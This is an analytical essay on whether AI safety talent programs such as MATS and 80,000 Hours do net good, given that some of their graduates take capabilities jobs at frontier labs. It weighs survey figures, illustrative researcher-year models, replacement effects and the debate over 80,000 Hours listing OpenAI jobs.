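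The disagreement is partly about how many people would have worked on safety without the movement. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI arrives in five years with the movement and in ten years without it. If 1,000 people work on safety throughout those five years, the total is 5,000 researcher-years. The movement then increases the total only if fewer than 500 people would have worked on safety during the ten years without it. This calculation leaves out how good the research is and whether it is easier to do on more advanced systems, both of which matter a great deal.

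Other companies might also have taken the labs' place. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 without OpenAI's help, and another company would surely have built a popular chatbot eventually. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable, though *Book review* questions this. Anyone who says that Google would have built these systems anyway should also ask whether it would have hired safety researchers. The two answers can differ, because investors and customers reward capable models more reliably than alignment research. But people who want to credit EA with the safety teams and excuse it for the labs often don't make the argument that this difference requires.

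MATS started after the labs and their first safety teams already existed, so it deserves little credit or blame for creating them. 80,000 Hours was around when OpenAI and Anthropic started and may deserve some credit and blame through the people it advised, but there's no good evidence that it led anyone to found a lab. The founders' own beliefs, Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing, and a few wealthy donors had much more to do with the labs' founding.

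Ngo says he can't be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because nobody can reason reliably about effects on that scale. He objects instead that people who set out to make AI safe ended up doing the opposite of what they intended, and that their community rarely challenged them. He thinks people with that record shouldn't have great power, even if things turn out well.

The commenter who asked for broader accounting also thinks that some programs are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. Roughly, the bad ones send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and the good ones put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By that standard, placing a graduate on a lab's safety team is not obviously a success. Another commenter in the same thread hoped that recent recruitment would produce few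 new lab employees, and called that "a plus not a minus".

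## How many graduates went into capabilities work, and does that cancel the gain?

Perhaps one in ten MATS alumni now works on capabilities, meaning work mainly intended to make AI systems more powerful or useful. No program seems to have published a full count, and estimates run from 1.4% to 11%, partly because they cover different people. At any of these rates, the capabilities graduates would cancel the gain only if each did several times as much harm as a safety graduate does good. Critics of the labs make a stronger argument that people in safety jobs also help the companies build and sell more powerful systems.

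### What counts as capabilities work

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, is the clearest case of capabilities work, because a better pretraining team usually means a more capable model. Even on a pretraining team, though, an engineer might spend most of her time removing instructions for making weapons from the training data.

Post-training is harder to classify. After pretraining, a lab trains the model further so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests and can finish long tasks such as writing software. The same person may work on honesty one month and on coding scores the next, using much the same methods.

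Some safety jobs produce methods that improve the product, as RLHF did. Ryan Kidd of MATS told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He was responding to the common comparison of capabilities work to a plane's engine and safety work to its steering. Once passengers trust the plane to land where they want, he said, they board it, which gives somebody a reason to build a faster engine. He was unsure whether RLHF had advanced capabilities unnecessarily, and thought someone else would soon have developed it anyway. The only way he could imagine to avoid such effects was a secret lab with completely loyal staff and enormous resources, which he considered very difficult.

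It makes sense to classify people by the main aim of their job and to estimate the side effects of safety work separately. If every safety researcher counted as a capabilities researcher, there would be no separate groups to compare.

People also change jobs, which a list of first jobs would miss. Someone hired for alignment may move to post-training two years later. Others go the opposite way, like the researchers Anthropic moved from pretraining to safeguards. In his 2023 post for MATS, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd counted alumni who went into industry as successes if they picked up skills that later got them alignment jobs.

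The ratio of safety to capabilities workers can depend more on how jobs are classified than on which jobs graduates take. Suppose 90 graduates work at a lab, with 60 in alignment and interpretability, 20 in post-training and 10 in pretraining. The ratio is 8 to 1 (80 to 10) if post-training counts as safety, but 2 to 1 (60 to 30) if it counts as capabilities.

### The published figures

| Figure | Who it covers | In capabilities work | Share |
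|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni survey, 2024 | 72 respondents, 46% of alumni from the first four programs | 1 | 1.4% |
| The same survey with two late replies added | 74 respondents | 3 | 4% |
| Clay's estimate, 2025 | 647 fellows from nine programs | About 30 at frontier labs outside the safety teams | 4.5% |
| Comment apparently from MATS, 2026 | Alumni in either safety or capabilities jobs | One for every eight in safety | 11% |

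In its 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni about their current work. About 35 of the 72 respondents had jobs or internships in alignment or control, another 21 or so were doing alignment research independently, and one was working on capabilities. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* left out the independent researchers and calculated that MATS sends three people into capabilities for every 100 it sends into safety. That figure depends on one person's answer, and one more capabilities researcher would have doubled it.

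MATS also published the job descriptions of three alumni who had chosen capabilities, two of whom replied too late to be included in the statistics. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third worked on startups meant to improve AI safety, which most people would not call capabilities work. These are the best-documented individual cases, although MATS doesn't name the people or say what they would have done without the program.

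The survey probably missed some alumni who went into capabilities work. Roughly 85 alumni didn't reply, and people who had gone into pretraining may have been less keen to tell a safety program about it. If one in ten of those who didn't reply worked on capabilities, the share among all alumni from those years would be about 6%.

Clay's rough 4.5% isn't quite the share of fellows doing capabilities work, because his 30 people could include policy staff and recruiters, and he left out anyone doing that work at a startup or a university. If none of the 30 came from the governance and journalism programs, they would make up about 7% of the other programs' fellows.

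The highest figure comes from a reply to the commenter who had worked out the three per 100. Citing MATS's long-term career data, the writer reports that "our alumni" hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. The reply also revises an estimate from Kidd's 2023 post, so he is probably the writer. The reply doesn't state how many people the ratio covers, when the data was collected or what counts as a capabilities job, and MATS does not seem to have published the data.

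The 8-to-1 ratio fits other things Kidd has said. He told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of MATS's 446 alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, and that about 98% were employed in some capacity. That makes about 357 people in safety and 80 in other work. At that ratio, about 45 of the 80 would be in capabilities, or 10% of all alumni.

It could also be consistent with Clay's estimate. If 20 of his 30 had been through MATS, and the alumni missing from his data went to similar places, the total for MATS would be about 41.

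80,000 Hours does not seem to publish a figure for the people it has advised.

### The neglectedness argument

Some people think the programs would still do good even if many graduates went into capabilities, because so few people work on safety. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 more people into each field. Capabilities would grow by 5% and safety by 50%, so the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

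On this reasoning, a program improves the ratio as long as it sends fewer than ten people into capabilities for each one it sends into safety. But the ratio may not be what matters. A critic could reply that the world now has 500 more people making AI more powerful and will get dangerous systems sooner.

A simple model can estimate how much of the gain in safety research is cancelled by graduates who go into capabilities work. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done 100,000 researcher-years of work. With 10,000 of them, that takes ten years, and 1,000 safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work in that time. If talent programs add 500 people to each field at the start, dangerous AI arrives in about nine and a half years, and safety researchers have done about 14,300 researcher-years of work by then. If the programs add 500 people only to safety, the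 total is 15,000. In this model, the capabilities graduates cancel about a seventh of the gain in safety research and bring dangerous AI forward by nearly six months.

In this model, the ratio of the two fields determines how much safety research gets done in time, so anyone who mainly wants more of it should accept that trade. The lost six months matter more to someone relying on things that more researchers can't speed up, such as a treaty, a new regulator, or experiments that must be done in sequence. In his 2023 post for MATS, Kidd wrote that the program was trying to "parallelize" the field by running many projects at once. He also thought that slower, more careful research in sequence would be wiser if advanced AI was further off.

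The argument also depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher. Many of the 10,000 might be doing work that doesn't bring dangerous AI closer. Suppose only 1,000 of them are bringing it closer, and dangerous AI needs 10,000 researcher-years of their work. If 500 people join that group and 500 join safety, the ratio of safety researchers to these capabilities researchers stays at 1 to 1, but dangerous AI arrives more than three years earlier. The safety field then has 50% more people but only two thirds of the time, so it does no more research than before.

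That is a serious problem for a program that sends half its graduates to frontier capabilities teams. But at a ratio of eight safety graduates to one capabilities graduate, 500 people entering safety work means only about 62 entering capabilities work. Even if only 1,000 capabilities researchers matter, the total amount of safety research rises by about 41%, and dangerous AI arrives seven months sooner.

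Adding people to either field achieves less than these numbers suggest. Progress at the labs depends heavily on computing power, so 50% more researchers would not make it 50% faster. Safety research has similar limits, including a shortage of people who can supervise newcomers.

### How much harm would cancel the gain?

In his 2023 post for MATS, Kidd guessed that one more MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers, because he thought most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety had more easy problems left to solve. He therefore argued that even if a cohort produced one to five capabilities researchers, which he considered very unlikely, the good done by the other fellows would far outweigh the harm.

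The 2026 comment goes much further. Its writer now thinks one new safety researcher might balance 100 new capabilities researchers, but adds that a ratio of 1 to 10 "isn't crazy". The writer doesn't explain the change. The ratio argument alone would not support it, because that would require 110,000 capabilities researchers for a safety field of about 1,100 people. There may be that many worldwide on a very broad definition. At the four companies that Glass.ai studied for Olson, all other employees, many of them in sales, law or administration, outnumbered safety staff by about 28 to 1.

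Both estimates are also for the median capabilities researcher. A MATS graduate on Anthropic's pretraining team is far from the median, because they work on some of the most capable models in the world, with far more computing power than most researchers will ever use. Their work is no less worrying because other capabilities researchers work on less risky things, such as image generation.

The table shows the combined effect of nine graduates, eight in safety and one in capabilities, under different assumptions. One unit is the good that one average safety graduate does.

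| Harm done by one capabilities graduate | Combined effect of the nine |
|---|---|
| 1/100 (the 2026 comment) | +7.99 |
| 1/10 | +7.9 |
| 1 | +7 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 20 | −12 |

With eight safety graduates for every capabilities graduate, the programs do far more good than harm whether we use 1/10 or 1/100. They break even only if one capabilities graduate does eight times as much harm as one safety graduate does good.

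Someone who thinks most safety research achieves very little could believe that one capabilities graduate outweighs many safety graduates, even without thinking capabilities researchers are especially dangerous. One participant in the thread under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that most current alignment work is useless, as is most work in any field, and that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand what is happening. If only one safety graduate in 20 does anything useful, and one capabilities graduate does as much harm as that person does good, each capabilities graduate does 20 times as much harm as the average safety graduate does good, and the program is a clear loss.

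Another participant questioned whether graduates who went into safety work should count as a gain at all, because alignment methods may work well on today's models but fail on much more intelligent ones. If a company takes each improvement as a reason to deploy a model slightly more powerful than its methods can handle, research that succeeds in the short run could lead to disaster. The participant no longer holds the most extreme version of this view but knows people who do.

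Side effects of this kind could easily outweigh the capabilities graduates' own work, because eight times as many graduates work in safety. Suppose each safety graduate speeds up capabilities a quarter as much as a capabilities graduate does. For every capabilities graduate, the eight in safety then add as much as two more, for a total of three. The program would break even if a capabilities researcher did about 2.7 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, compared with eight times if there were no side effects. Even if the program kept all its graduates out of capabilities work, two thirds of the harm would remain.

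Capabilities researchers who know the safety arguments might also be quicker to switch to safety work when new evidence appears, or they might use what they learned to build better models. The commenter who made the neglectedness argument guessed that the overall effect was good.

### Would somebody else have done the capabilities work?

A lab that couldn't hire a MATS graduate for pretraining would usually hire another engineer, and it would usually find someone else for a safety job too. People who account for replacement only among capabilities hires, or only among safety hires, can reach almost any conclusion they like about whether the capabilities work cancels the gain.

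If 80 graduates went into safety and 10 into capabilities, and the labs would have filled 80% of both kinds of job anyway, the graduates would add 16 people to safety and two to capabilities, so the ratio would still be 8 to 1. A defender of the programs who counts all 80 safety graduates, but only the two extra people in capabilities, gets 40 to 1. A critic who counts only the 16 extra people in safety, but all 10 capabilities graduates, gets 1.6 to 1.

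The two replacement rates may differ, however. A capabilities team with plenty of money might hire everyone who meets its standard, while a safety team has a fixed number of places. If the labs would have replaced 80% of the safety graduates but only half of the capabilities graduates, the net additions become 16 to safety and five to capabilities, or about 3 to 1. On the other hand, far more engineers want to work on powerful models than on alignment, which should make capabilities staff easier to replace. Nobody seems to have measured either rate.

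The result also depends on what the graduates would have done without the program. Kidd argued in his 2023 post for MATS that most fellows would have ended up in AI or machine learning anyway. The median fellow at the time was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. If he was right, MATS isn't responsible for most of its graduates who went into capabilities, and it may have drawn other people away from that work. Suppose 20 of the 80 safety graduates would otherwise have taken capabilities jobs, and the labs hired replacements for 80% of them. Capabilities teams would have lost four people, more than the two they gained.

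Some people in the field have proposed recruiting capabilities researchers into safety, partly to slow the labs down. This is a weak way to slow them because the labs would replace most of the people who left. In this example, if 20 researchers switched, only four fewer people would work on capabilities.

A student who would have "worked in machine learning anyway" might have ended up at a bank or an insurance company. A fellowship with a mentor at a frontier lab gives that student skills, friends and a reference that could help them join the lab's capabilities teams. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the program, and was less than 70% sure this was good.

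MATS tried to deter people who mainly wanted a career in industry. According to the 2023 post, it paid much less than most fellows could have earned in an industry internship, and applicants had to engage seriously with difficult questions about AI safety. The low pay may discourage them less now. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab might earn around $350,000 a year, so a few months on a modest stipend would be a good investment for anyone who hoped to get in. But he also said the labs pay safety staff at the same rates as everyone else. A graduate who has already joined a safety team therefore has little financial reason to leave it for pretraining.

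### The case against safety jobs at the labs

In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) argues that a safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should expect to do more harm than good. This argument applies even to the eight safety graduates.

He thinks the technical task is hopeless because safety researchers are looking for general ways to contain AI models while their colleagues keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also thinks the safety researchers' methods help the company sell its products, and that research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.

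His other objections are about the companies. Competition pushes them towards commercial work, and managers can make safety staff choose between doing research they never signed up for and losing their jobs. Staff who work long hours among equally well-paid colleagues find it harder to judge whether the work is safe. A safety team also makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, influence politicians and win customers.

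If only the technical objection is right, safety work at the labs wastes talent but does no harm, so any harm has to come from side effects. RLHF is a safety method that helped sell a product, but that doesn't mean interpretability or tests for deception help nearly as much. The history of OpenAI's safety teams gives some support to Ellen's worry about competitive pressure. Anthropic's transfers from capabilities to safeguards are evidence that managers can also move people the way he would want, at least after a scare.

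One commenter replied to Ellen's post that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still advertise its commitment to safety almost as effectively. The commenter would even encourage safety-minded people to take capabilities jobs, because they may see developments that the safety team doesn't, and colleagues may find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a professional safety researcher.

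This depends on the company listening and on the person staying worried. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's firing makes it less certain that the company will listen. As for staying worried, a participant in the 2024 argument about OpenAI described a friend who had thought hard about working there and concluded that it was good alignment work. A few months after leaving, the friend was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed.

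Ellen also answers the replacement argument. One person who refuses a job changes little, but if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending the labs, a whole community would notice and might start trying to restrict the labs' work. He would rather the labs had to hire less talented, less respectable-looking people. As with the talent programs, the labs might be able to replace one person but not everyone at once, and a replacement from outside the movement can't give a company the movement's reputation for altruism.

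He doesn't say how likely such a boycott would be to work. If most of the community ignored it, it would mainly remove some of the most worried employees from the labs.

### 80,000 Hours and its job board

In May 2023 Ellen wrote to 80,000 Hours about the lab jobs on its job board. The organization removed one, a software engineering job on a team that handled human feedback data, because it looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. About nine months later, Ellen complained that the board still included jobs such as prompt engineer, product research engineer and IT support. 80,000 Hours described its listings as handpicked to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, and Ellen thought most visitors would click through to an application without reading about the drawbacks.

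80,000 Hours replied under his post that it disagreed with him about safety research at the labs. It thought working at a lab could be the best step for some of its readers, "even in non-safety roles", and said this was the main reason it listed such jobs.

In its advice at the time, which Ellen quotes, 80,000 Hours was more cautious than on its job board. It told readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and said the right choice depended on the person and the job. It guessed that slower progress in capabilities would be better, other things being equal. But it also said that the line between safety and capabilities research was extremely fuzzy, that a leading and careful project could be a huge force for good, and that people could gain skills and useful contacts at a lab.

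One reason 80,000 Hours gave for why faster progress might be safer was that computing power might keep growing while AI research slowed down. When research sped up again, companies could use all the accumulated chips at once, making progress more sudden and harder to control. Ellen replied that chipmakers expand production because AI companies buy so many chips, so slower AI development would also mean fewer chips. If so, this argument for capabilities work is much weaker.

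The dispute resumed in mid-2024, after OpenAI had lost much of its safety staff and the public had learned of its secret and punitive exit agreements. Critics called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. The manager of the job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, and said he had lost confidence that it would put existential safety first. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. It kept those because it thought the world would be better off if talented people did that work, even at a reckless company, for example by helping to keep OpenAI's models from leaking.

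He also said the job board was not meant to endorse employers. The critics replied that a listing looked like an endorsement anyway, and that people who trusted 80,000 Hours would conclude OpenAI was a good place to work. One organiser of AI safety groups considered telling people not to trust 80,000 Hours' advice unless it added warnings. By then, the listings for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic linked to 80,000 Hours' article on working at an AI company, which was close to what Ellen had asked for.

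Much of the argument was about whether the jobs OpenAI called "safety" were really safety work. One participant gave a 55% chance that such a job had much to do with existential safety, and a 25% chance that it did more good than harm. Another thought 55% was too low, because OpenAI's job descriptions made it fairly clear which jobs were about the long-term problem and which were about ordinary misuse. A third applied a much stricter test, that any qualified person in the job would advance safety faster than capabilities, and put the chance that OpenAI had even one job that met it near zero.

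Participants also disagreed about how the harm would happen. Some expected a gradual drift, with managers asking alignment researchers for work that helps the product and might also help safety, and new employees able to refuse only so many times. Few expected OpenAI to order an alignment researcher onto a capabilities team. Researchers who drifted would still be on the safety team, so every count in the table of published figures would include them as successes.

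The change of policy at 80,000 Hours also affects how to read its results. Someone who found a job at OpenAI through the 80,000 Hours job board in 2023 might have gone into product engineering or IT support, whereas someone who found one just after the change should have gone into safety or security. 80,000 Hours would count both under OpenAI when it breaks down its placements by employer.
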